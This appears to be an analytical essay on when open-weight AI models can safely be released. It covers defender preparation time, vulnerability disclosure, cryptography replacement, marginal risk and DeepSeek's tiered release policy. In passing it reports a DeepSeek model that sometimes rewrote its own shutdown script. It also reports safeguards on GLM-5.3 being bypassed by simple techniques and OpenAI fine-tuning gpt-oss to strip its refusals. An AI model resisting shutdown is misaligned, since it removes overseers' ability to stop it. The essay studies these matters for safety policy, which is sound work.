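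Defenders rarely start on the first day. If they start *s* months after the ability appears, the formula becomes

exposure = max(0, *s* + *D* − *L*)

With a good forecast, defenders can start before the ability exists, which makes *s* negative. To gain time, Toner recommends delaying open release somewhat and getting better at predicting what the next models will do. She gives the example of company trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. In 2025 she thought that the warning about known pathogens had already come and that work on defences should begin.

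An open-weight model complicates this because all its abilities are released together. A developer cannot release its translation skill this month and its knowledge of virology in five years unless it first removes that knowledge, which is difficult. The safe lag for the whole model is therefore the largest *D* among its dangerous abilities.

The values of *D* in the table are illustrative. Eight months for software flaws is a guess that allows time to find and fix the flaws and install the fixes. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google aims to replace its own encryption by 2029, which roughly matches the 36 months for cryptography. Sixty months for biology is one reading of "multi-year", which is how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described the task. For the lag, three months is about what Raschka found for general ability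 in early December 2026, six is close to Barry's estimate for cyber capability, and twelve is included for comparison.

| Domain | Time defenders need (*D*) | Exposure if *L* = 3 | Exposure if *L* = 6 | Exposure if *L* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 8 months | 5 months | 2 months | none |
| Cryptography | 36 months | 33 months | 30 months | 24 months |
| Biology | 60 months | 57 months | 54 months | 48 months |

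Lengthening the lag from six months to twelve ends the exposure in software, where defenders work quickly, but shortens it by only a ninth in biology, where they work slowly. The release of a model with all three abilities would have to wait 60 months, even for people who wanted it for programming or translation. If its developer could remove the biological ability, the wait would fall to 36 months, and removing the cryptographic ability too would reduce it to eight.

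The three periods can also start at different times. If closed models gained the biological ability in mid-2025 and the software ability in April 2026, the biological defences would be ready in mid-2030 and the software defences in December 2026. The earliest safe release date is when the last necessary defence is ready, and it comes sooner if people started on the slow defences early.

Exposure measures how long defences fall short, but not how much damage results. Lambert's view that an open-weight Mythos Preview would have been "fine" in April 2026 implies that months of exposure to better hacking are bearable. He later questioned the word "fine" and wrote that the software industry faces an expensive, forced change in how it works. Few people would accept even one month in which anyone could make a pandemic virus. A safety limit could reasonably allow some exposure in software but none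 in biology.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use this preparation time by withholding Mythos Preview from the public and giving it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find flaws in their own software first. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, put their combined total at more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious.

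Checking and patching flaws then became the slow steps. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where Mythos Preview reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. By late May, security firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, including some that nobody had checked, and the maintainers had patched 75. Several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

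The security expert Bruce Schneier found the numbers suspicious, objecting in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust findings it would not describe. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which appears to conflict with AISI's tests, where it made one of the largest jumps on record. Anthropic has a reason to withhold details, because researchers by convention wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before publishing it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Many of the reports were also recent, but Anthropic concedes that the low number of patches reflects a real shortage of people to write them.

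Later evidence hasn't settled whether the fixing caught up. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of Glasswing findings after five months and could not reconcile it with the claim that maintainers had fixed 421 of them. The main list contained 82 entries with one kind of public identifier and 77 with another. Some projects fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so fixes missing from the record may still have been made. Because Anthropic had updated the record only twice, its dates don't show when each finding became public, and outsiders cannot use it to work out how long defenders took. Even 421 fixes would be few compared with the nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic expected to confirm from its first scans.

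Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says the difference is largely because volunteers maintain much open-source software and have to coordinate each disclosure. *D* therefore depends heavily on who has to fix the flaws. A model that finds flaws faster does not shorten *D* for a volunteer who already has too many reports to read.

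A patch protects users only once they install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, explain that Epoch AI's Firefox attack relied on the *patch gap*, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. They gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. For about $1,000 of computing, the model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. Attackers who use this method don't need to discover the flaws themselves, because the fixes show where they were. A programme that produces thousands of patches can therefore increase the danger to people who update late, unless software makers also deliver the patches faster.

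Anthropic considers the head start over. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In their simulations, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those of the Claude models. Z.ai had published the weights less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, and Barry's figure of six to seven months for the lag suggests that GLM-5.3 may not have quite reached Mythos Preview's level. By November, though, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched the newer Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so the disagreement over when open models caught up with Mythos Preview is about a couple of months at most.

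OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is aimed at a wider group of defenders. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reports that Daybreak still has tiers. The Blue tier supports ordinary defensive work with OpenAI's main models, and the Red tier gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive work. Applicants must share extended personal information. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when the company prepared to release its Astra model in September, it said it would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to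 trusted testers.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

Encryption is a case where the defence is known but takes years to install. Most secure connections depend on mathematical problems that are hard to solve without a secret key, mainly through RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large quantum computer could break both, so engineers have been replacing them for years with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

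In July 2026, defenders got their first warning that AI could find weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal because the world was already choosing new algorithms and could learn which ones withstand attack before depending on them.

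On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced a more serious discovery. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards, and they withheld their methods and the dates of discovery. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier.

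Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the country's most sensitive systems to hurry. According to Otto, it told them to list where they use vulnerable algorithms and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed, and that he advised organisations to assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

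In this case defenders got their warning before any public model had the ability, so *s* may be negative. Outsiders cannot calculate it without the dates. The announcement also has a drawback, because other laboratories learn from it that there is something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that American companies are not the only ones doing such research. If a future open model can find the same weaknesses, keeping the method secret will no longer matter.

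The time needed varies widely between organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves less than seven months. Google's target is 2029, and a 2026 executive order brought the deadline for US federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030. If open models found the weaknesses in seven months, the two AI companies would be ready, but agencies that kept to the federal deadline would be exposed for more than two years. A security executive whom Otto quotes expects infrastructure operators and others short of money and staff to have the most trouble. New encryption also cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded and can decrypt later, so even an organisation that switches before the weaknesses are found may have long-lived secrets exposed.

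Post-quantum encryption might itself need replacing. In the same week, Anthropic released separate research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the main post-quantum standards. The research found no practical break, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the standards' mathematics over the long run. Organisations that make their encryption easy to replace would have a much smaller *D* the next time, which is why the NSA's advisory gives replaceability as much weight as the strength of any one algorithm.

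### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The *offence–defence balance* is the relative effect of a technology on attack and defence. It determines how far a defender with a strong model can counter an attacker who also has one.

Defenders are relatively well placed in software. They search for the same flaws as attackers, but a program's owner can search before publishing it. A patch can also be copied to millions of machines with almost no effort, permanently removing the flaw from them. For these reasons, Anthropic expects code to become far safer in the long run. It sees the main danger in the interim, while people find flaws quickly but fix them slowly.

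Defenders may find it much harder to prepare in time for biological threats. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei answered the industry letter supporting open weights. He agreed that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good but rejected the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more. He argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did when the US government rushed to develop Covid vaccines. Even if defenders design a vaccine faster, they still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to billions of people.

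Amodei presents this as a worry for testing to resolve, and no experiment has measured the biological balance directly. The length of *D* also depends on which defence counts as adequate. Toner, who stresses that she is no expert in biosecurity, lists several that need no new vaccine, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks earlier. A government could put some of these in place sooner than a new vaccine, though they would reduce the danger without removing it. They require money and a decision to adopt them, not early access to a frontier model, so a biological version of Glasswing would do little to shorten the wait.

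The case for open weights is strongest in cyber security, where confidential data and closed models' filters can keep people from using a hosted service. Anthropic now lets verified professionals use its models without some of those filters, but their data still goes to an outside supplier. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against the OpenAI model that had broken into its systems. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, according to The Next Web.

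Delangue's point holds for defences that others can copy and run. Cisco, for instance, has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, and any company can use them privately. One successful defence by a company full of AI specialists is weaker evidence that a small water utility could do the same, because the utility may have the same model but no staff who know how to use it. The argument also does not apply to biology. A clinic with a better open model still cannot make vaccines, so the case for strong open models in cyber security does not justify publishing one with dangerous biological abilities.

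### Releasing weights after a fixed delay

Under *timed release*, a developer first offers a model through its own servers or to selected defenders, then publishes the weights after a set period. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was one example. Moonshot's hosted launch of Kimi K3.1 Pro had a similar effect, whatever Moonshot's reasons were.

The software industry already gives maintainers time to fix individual flaws. By convention, a maintainer has 90 days to write a patch before the flaw is made public, and the fixed deadline discourages delay. A known release date for weights could similarly push companies that neglect their security to act, and it would assure users of open models that the weights are coming. But a single flaw usually has one responsible maintainer, while a new model may expose flaws in thousands of products, some of which nobody maintains. Özcan and colleagues found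 no common industry standard for when developers should publish weights, so there is no agreed length for the delay.

A delay of *d* months adds *d* months to the lag, provided that no other developer publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. Z.ai's two-week pause was far too short for most defenders to prepare. If defenders need the illustrative eight months to deal with software flaws and the lag is five months, the pause would have cut the exposure from three months to two and a half. Anthropic gives two weeks as the average time to patch a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, not counting the time users take to install the patch.

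People also don't necessarily use a longer delay to prepare. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June 2026 intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told business leaders that the timeline was months, not years. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that at the end of August, more than four months after Glasswing began, over 100 companies were still warning in an open letter that organisations had "a limited window" to strengthen their defences. The letter suggests that many hospitals and water plants had not used the time, although Glasswing's partners plainly had.

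Lambert mentions reports that October's wave of vulnerabilities strained the specialists who respond to attacks. He takes this as a sign that the system was working, because people were finding and fixing the flaws. But too little preparation time would also have strained these specialists, and the disclosures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test, which nobody appears to have run, would follow a fixed sample of organisations from the announcement of a closed model to the release of an open equivalent and record how many had installed the relevant fixes.

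Early access also divides defenders into those who have it and those who wait. Suppose a utility needs eight months of work with a frontier-level model and can get one only when the weights come out. Then *s* equals *L*, the two cancel in the formula, and the utility is exposed for eight months however long the lag was. A longer lag would help the utility only indirectly, through patches that companies with early access write for software it also uses, or through precautions that don't need AI.

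Developers have tried to widen access. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, with a focus on sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* that too many defenders still lack frontier models. Each addition also raises the chance of admitting an untrustworthy user, so including all defenders would come close to a public release.

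Governments may narrow the group again. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprints a CNBC report, cites unnamed sources who said in July that the White House would decide which companies could join such programmes. A White House official denied this and said the companies decide for themselves. But the administration had blocked Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for several weeks in June on national security grounds. A foreign hospital that depends on American early-access programmes could lose access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct, so an open model is safer for it to plan around.

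Timed release becomes less useful if AI progress speeds up, because a lag of the same length can cover a larger jump in ability. After the large jumps of April 2026, a model released five months behind Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 gave the public more new hacking ability than one released five months behind their predecessors.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose each month of frontier progress creates *g* units of defensive work, and defenders complete *r* units a month. They have to finish the work created in the first *t* months by month *t* + *L*, when open models reach that level. If *g* is larger than *r*, they manage this only until

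*t* = *rL* / (*g* − *r*)

If the lag is five months and defenders complete 10 of the 12 units of new work that arise each month, they stay ahead of open models for 25 months of frontier progress. If faster progress raises the new work to 20 units a month, they stay ahead for only five months of progress. Doubling the lag would extend this to ten months, but they would still fall behind afterwards unless they worked faster or frontier progress slowed.

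AI can speed up defence too. Customers who patch thousands of flaws in three weeks are raising *r*, and in software *r* might keep pace with *g*. That is much less likely where defenders have to replace equipment or build factories. The same people may also have to deal with several threats at once. In December 2026 many security teams had to replace their encryption while dealing with the flood of software flaws, so each job will probably take longer than it would have alone. Toner says that if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval, "I don’t particularly like our chances."

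She also raises the possibility that someone invents a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no lag in which to prepare, and delaying the next release would not help, because other people would already have the existing models' weights on their machines.

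## How developers decide whether weights can be released

Nobody can withdraw the open models already in circulation, so developers often judge a new one by how much it would add to them. The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it creates beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If *R*₀ is the risk of some harm without the release and *R*₁ is the risk with it, then

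marginal risk = *R*₁ − *R*₀

A model that explains how to pick a lock has almost no marginal risk, because books and videos explain it too.

### Estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for estimating marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Suppose fraudsters could use an open model to write personal emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. An analyst would take six steps:

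1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what they want.
2. Establish how common this fraud is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences, such as spam filters and two-step logins, deal with it.
4. Gather evidence of how much more the fraudsters achieve with the open model.
5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the increase.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

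The third step can change the answer. A model may write a far more convincing phishing email, but the email still has to get past the spam filter, and a stolen password is of little use if the company also asks for a code from the employee's phone. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse and concluded that the research was not yet enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. An experiment that shows only that a model can write a phishing email does not address most of the six steps.

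The result also depends on what attackers would use if the new model did not exist. Suppose an amateur with the new model succeeds at some attack 10% of the time.

| What the amateur would use otherwise | Success without the new model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 2% | 8 points |
| A closed model with its safeguards on | 4% | 6 points |
| The best existing open model | 9% | 1 point |

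If the amateur can run the existing open model, the last row is the fairest measure of what one more release would change. But if that model needs eight data-centre chips and the new one runs on a laptop, the amateur's alternative may be the closed model, in which case the marginal risk is six points, which a comparison of the two open models' scores would not show.

Test results also depend on the attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often define the attacker vaguely, which makes their tests hard to interpret or compare. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model might be no help to a state laboratory but a great help to a biology student with a year to spare. Zhang wants developers to specify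 the attacker before testing, as medical researchers register the plan of a trial before they see its results. Otherwise a developer could respond to a disappointing result by deciding that the attacker was unrealistic.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI made unusually thorough comparisons before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. It had announced a delay that summer, citing safety concerns, and Özcan and colleagues thought the delay might set a precedent for testing open-weight models before release. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

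OpenAI's researchers assumed that a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power would retrain gpt-oss-120b, so they did this themselves first, using a method they call *malicious fine-tuning*. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which removed its refusals, and then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber security. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and had the model practise them with a web browser. For cyber security, it practised capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

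The retrained model then had to pass two comparisons. The first was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below "High" on its own risk scale. In biology, "High" means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, so OpenAI concluded that it too was below "High". The newer ChatGPT Agent, also closed, would not have worked as the reference, because OpenAI had started treating it as "High" in biology as a precaution less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss. Scoring below a model that might already be too dangerous would not show that gpt-oss was safe to release.

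The second comparison was with existing open models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available in open models but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss for the evaluation but tested the other models as released. This probably exaggerated what gpt-oss would add, since retraining could have improved the other models too.

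Zhang notes that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on one test of the practical know-how needed to troubleshoot laboratory work. R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These results are consistent with a low marginal risk from releasing gpt-oss-120b, because other open models could already do the same. But a test on which every strong model scores close to an expert is poor at distinguishing between them, and it cannot establish that their shared level of ability is safe.

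OpenAI had outsiders review the method, sharing a draft and unpublished details with the computer scientist Daniel Kang, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and METR. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, for instance by adding a test of whether the model could find mistakes in laboratory protocols. The reviewers assessed the experiment's design and write-up but did not retrain the model themselves.

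Malicious fine-tuning is a much better test of an open model than asking the released version dangerous questions, and few attackers could match OpenAI's training tools and staff. But it only estimates the worst case at one date, because better training methods and agent software have appeared since August 2025 and anyone can apply them to the same weights. The malicious training also covered only biology and cyber security, so it provides little evidence about manipulation or about a model escaping its operator's control.

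Another weakness of the comparison with other open models is that if every developer uses the strongest existing one as its baseline, the least cautious developer determines what the others may publish. Nobody required the developers of R1 and Kimi K2 to test them as OpenAI tested gpt-oss, yet the release of those models made gpt-oss easier to justify.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek made comparison a standing rule in the 12-page summary of its risk policy, published on 3 December 2026. The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, lists behaviour this includes, such as self-replication, deception, seeking power and resisting changes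 to the model's goals.

In each domain, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The model's tendencies matter most for loss of control. Yicai's reporter 刘 explains that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that is also inclined to. The distinction is less useful for misuse by people, because an attacker with the weights can train the inclination into the model.

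The third question has different answers for a hosted service and for published weights, so DeepSeek approves them separately, and a model can pass for hosting but fail for download. Before it publishes weights, DeepSeek requires a retest in all four domains without server-side filters. This retest is less demanding than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss because it leaves the model's trained refusals in place, while OpenAI removed the refusals and then trained the model to be more dangerous.

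DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest model anyone can download and with the leading closed models that customers can use through an interface. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the three resulting tiers.

| Tier | Ability in the domain | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
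| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis, risk-reducing measures and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Committee approval and a red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin |

A *red line* is an outcome or level of ability that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable regardless of what other models can do. Red-line analysis estimates the risk that remains after all safeguards and compares it with that line. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy takes its red-line categories from a framework written by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI also tested DeepSeek's August model.

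For L2 models, DeepSeek must prioritize measures that still work after release, such as changes to the training data rather than server filters. It must also complete the tests without filters and consider releasing the model in stages. For every domain, evaluators record how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, how uncertain they are and why, what this release adds, and what releases have added cumulatively. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives the fullest account of these requirements.

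DeepSeek will not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It can instead pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also separates the staff who evaluate models from those who manage releases, which should make it harder for product managers with launch deadlines to influence test results.

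DeepSeek weighs possible misuse against the benefits open weights bring to defenders, who can run a model privately and build their own tools. Counting these benefits is compatible with a safety limit if defenders use the model to fix software before anyone attacks it, because that lowers the remaining risk. DeepSeek also counts economic growth and academic research as benefits, but these do not make an attack less likely. If the committee let them offset a risk above the red line, it would be treating the limit as a trade-off.

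### Classifying an invented model

As an example of how the tiers work, suppose DeepSeek has finished a model called Heron and scores it from 0 to 100 in each domain, where a higher score means more dangerous ability.

| Domain | Heron | Strongest open model | Strongest closed model | Heron's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 58 | 75 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 71 | 66 | 70 | L3 |
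| Harmful manipulation | 48 | 55 | 60 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 52 | L1 |
| Average | 55.25 | 56 | 64.25 | – |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that overall benchmark rankings do not determine the tier. DeepSeek would have to treat Heron as L3 in biology because it is slightly better in that field than any public closed model. On average, Heron scores below the strongest open models, so a rule based on the average would make it L1.

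In 2025 Anthropic said its closed Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons, and added safeguards. The May update of DeepSeek's open R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues treat the contrast as evidence of inconsistent standards, but note that those benchmarks do not match Anthropic's risk measures. A model can score higher than another in mathematics and programming but much lower on knowledge of pathogens. Only tests of the ability to help make weapons can settle whether R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4.

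Heron's weights come as one file, so the strictest tier determines whether DeepSeek can publish them. The company could still offer Heron through its servers with biology filters while the red-line analysis continues. If the analysis found no safety margin, DeepSeek could try to remove the biological ability and test again. If that worked, Heron would be L2 because of its cyber score, and would still need risk-reducing measures and the committee's approval.

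One point separates Heron from L2 in biology. If repeated tests of the same model vary by three points, chance could decide the tier. A cautious evaluator would use the higher tier whenever the scores are that close, which requires some extra analysis but does not automatically block the release.

The tiers are based on ability, so they are less informative about loss of control. DeepSeek's August model trailed the best open models in every area Concordia AI tested and would probably be rated L1 throughout, yet it sometimes rewrote its own shutdown script. DeepSeek's ordinary assessment also covers such tendencies, but the tier alone would not prompt a closer examination.

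### Small steps and moving references

Suppose an amateur with the best open model has a 5% chance of carrying out some serious attack, and developers regard any increase below one percentage point as negligible. Ten releases that each add 0.9 points would nearly triple the chance, to 14%, yet every developer could correctly report a negligible marginal risk. If five companies each released two such models a year, this would take one year.

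Each of these developers has done the arithmetic correctly. When the tenth considers its release, the first nine models are already public, so withholding the tenth would lower the danger by only 0.9 points. A marginal risk assessment correctly shows whether one more release makes a noticeable difference, but nobody is responsible for judging whether the whole series should have happened.

One remedy is to compare every model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model of January 2025. The tenth release would then count as an increase of nine points. DeepSeek's requirement to record cumulative contributions is a step towards this, but recording them does not prevent a release unless the company also limits the total.

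A comparison with closed models creates a different problem, because the closed models keep improving. Heron's biology tier could change like this without any change to Heron:

| Month | Heron | Strongest open model | Strongest closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 71 | 66 | 70 | L3 |
| March | 71 | 66 | 72 | L2 |
| August | 71 | 73 | 77 | L1 |

In March, an American company releases a better closed model and Heron drops to L2. By August, another developer has published a stronger open model, so Heron is L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment, even though a novice could do as much with it as in January.

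The drop from L2 to L1 has some justification. An attacker who wanted Heron's help could already download a better model, so releasing Heron would add little risk, assuming Heron is no cheaper or easier to run. The drop from L3 to L2 is much harder to defend. The new closed model has filters, monitoring and account bans, so it does not give an attacker what Heron's weights would. If the strongest open model still scores 66, publishing Heron in March adds as much danger as it would have in January.

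One argument for relaxing the rule as closed models advance is that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. They may already have spent months preparing for the abilities of a model that is no longer at the frontier. But two months would be a very short time to prepare for a new biological ability. The argument also requires evidence that defenders have used the time, which a comparison of model scores does not provide.

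The moving reference can also make the rule stricter. DeepSeek compares its models with closed ones that customers can use, so a model that OpenAI or Anthropic keeps internal does not raise the threshold for L3. If American laboratories stopped releasing stronger models for a year, DeepSeek's next model might reach L3 even though stronger ones existed. Once one of those models went on sale, the same DeepSeek model could fall to L2. The American laboratories' commercial decisions would then affect how carefully DeepSeek examined its own weights.

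### Whether red lines solve the problem

A red line stays fixed when other models improve. In the example of ten small releases, a red line at a 10% chance of success would allow the first five, which bring the chance to 9.5%, and block the sixth, which would bring it to 10.4%. It would also treat Heron the same way in January and March.

Under DeepSeek's policy, a model that matches or exceeds the strongest open model is at least L2 and needs a red-line analysis. DeepSeek therefore has to do this analysis every time a release would raise the highest open ability, which should prevent its own releases from gradually crossing the red line. A model that drops from L3 to L2 still needs the analysis, but the burden of proof changes. At L3, DeepSeek must establish a safety margin, while at L2 it can proceed with the committee's approval if it does not find the remaining risk unacceptable.

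The gap in the policy is at L1. If another company published a model well beyond DeepSeek's red line in biology, DeepSeek could classify anything slightly weaker as L1 and skip the analysis. The first company would have done most of the damage, but a second dangerous model could still add to it, for example by running on cheaper hardware or working in a language the first handled badly. Applying the red line at every tier would close this gap, but it would also hold back models that add little to what people can already download.

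The larger difficulty is measuring the distance to the line. If *B* is the red line, *R* the estimated risk after safeguards, and *u* an allowance for error, then

safety margin = *B* − (*R* + *u*)

Suppose DeepSeek estimates that an amateur with Heron's weights would have a 6% chance of success, and *B* is 10%. An evaluator who thinks the tests are good might set *u* at two percentage points, leaving a margin of two. A colleague who thinks real attackers will get more out of the model might set it at five, leaving a margin of minus one. Both choices are defensible, and the release depends on which the committee accepts. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits.

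Experts can judge the same field very differently. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological material, and found that these could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation focused on general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert performance. Both agreed that making a biological weapon still took considerable expertise. A committee relying on the first report would probably choose a smaller safety margin than one relying on the second.

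Better tests will help only up to a point. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, despite extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. It expected that it might soon be unable to rule out its next threshold with current methods. If that is right, an honest estimate of *u* will often be too large to leave any margin for a model at the frontier. DeepSeek's L3 rule would then amount to a ban in biology, unless the committee accepted weaker evidence.

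Outsiders would have trouble telling which had happened. DeepSeek promises that each release's model card will name the risks it evaluated, summarize the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give its reasons for releasing the model. It does not commit to publishing the full margin analysis, so a reader could learn that a margin existed without learning its size, where the line was or how much error the evaluators allowed for.

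Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret, because a detailed account of how a model helps make a pathogen could help an attacker. But the same secrecy would protect a committee that approved a model because a competitor was about to release one. Most of the committee's members work for the company, and 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether developers will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. One reason for doubt is that Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, according to Özcan and colleagues. The framework did not require one.

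An outside body could check the analysis confidentially. Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing national AI safety institutes with security agencies, so that evaluators can use classified knowledge and publish only their conclusions. They also point to the *safety case*, a format the UK AI Security Institute has worked on, in which a developer makes a precise claim about a model's safety and gives the evidence and reasoning for it. In a safety case for Heron, the developer would have to state *B*, *R* and *u* or explain why it could not, and a reviewer could reject the case if *u* were too small. DeepSeek's policy lets the committee invite outside experts but does not require an independent check of the margin.

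### Choosing a safer reference

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, also lets developers compare models, but it restricts which models they can use as a reference. A company that has signed the Code can do less testing for a particular risk, mainly by not bringing in independent evaluators, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*.

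A model can normally serve as a reference only if it has passed the Code's full risk assessment. The company must also know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards to make a meaningful comparison. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the company must have no reason to expect it to cause a materially different kind of harm.

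Heron's manipulation score of 48 would make it L1 under DeepSeek's policy, because a published model scores 55. Under the Code, that model would not count as a reference if its developer had never assessed it properly, or if DeepSeek knew too little about how it worked. One careless release therefore could not lower the standard for everyone else. Small increases are also less likely to accumulate, because each new model has to match its reference, not just stay close to it.

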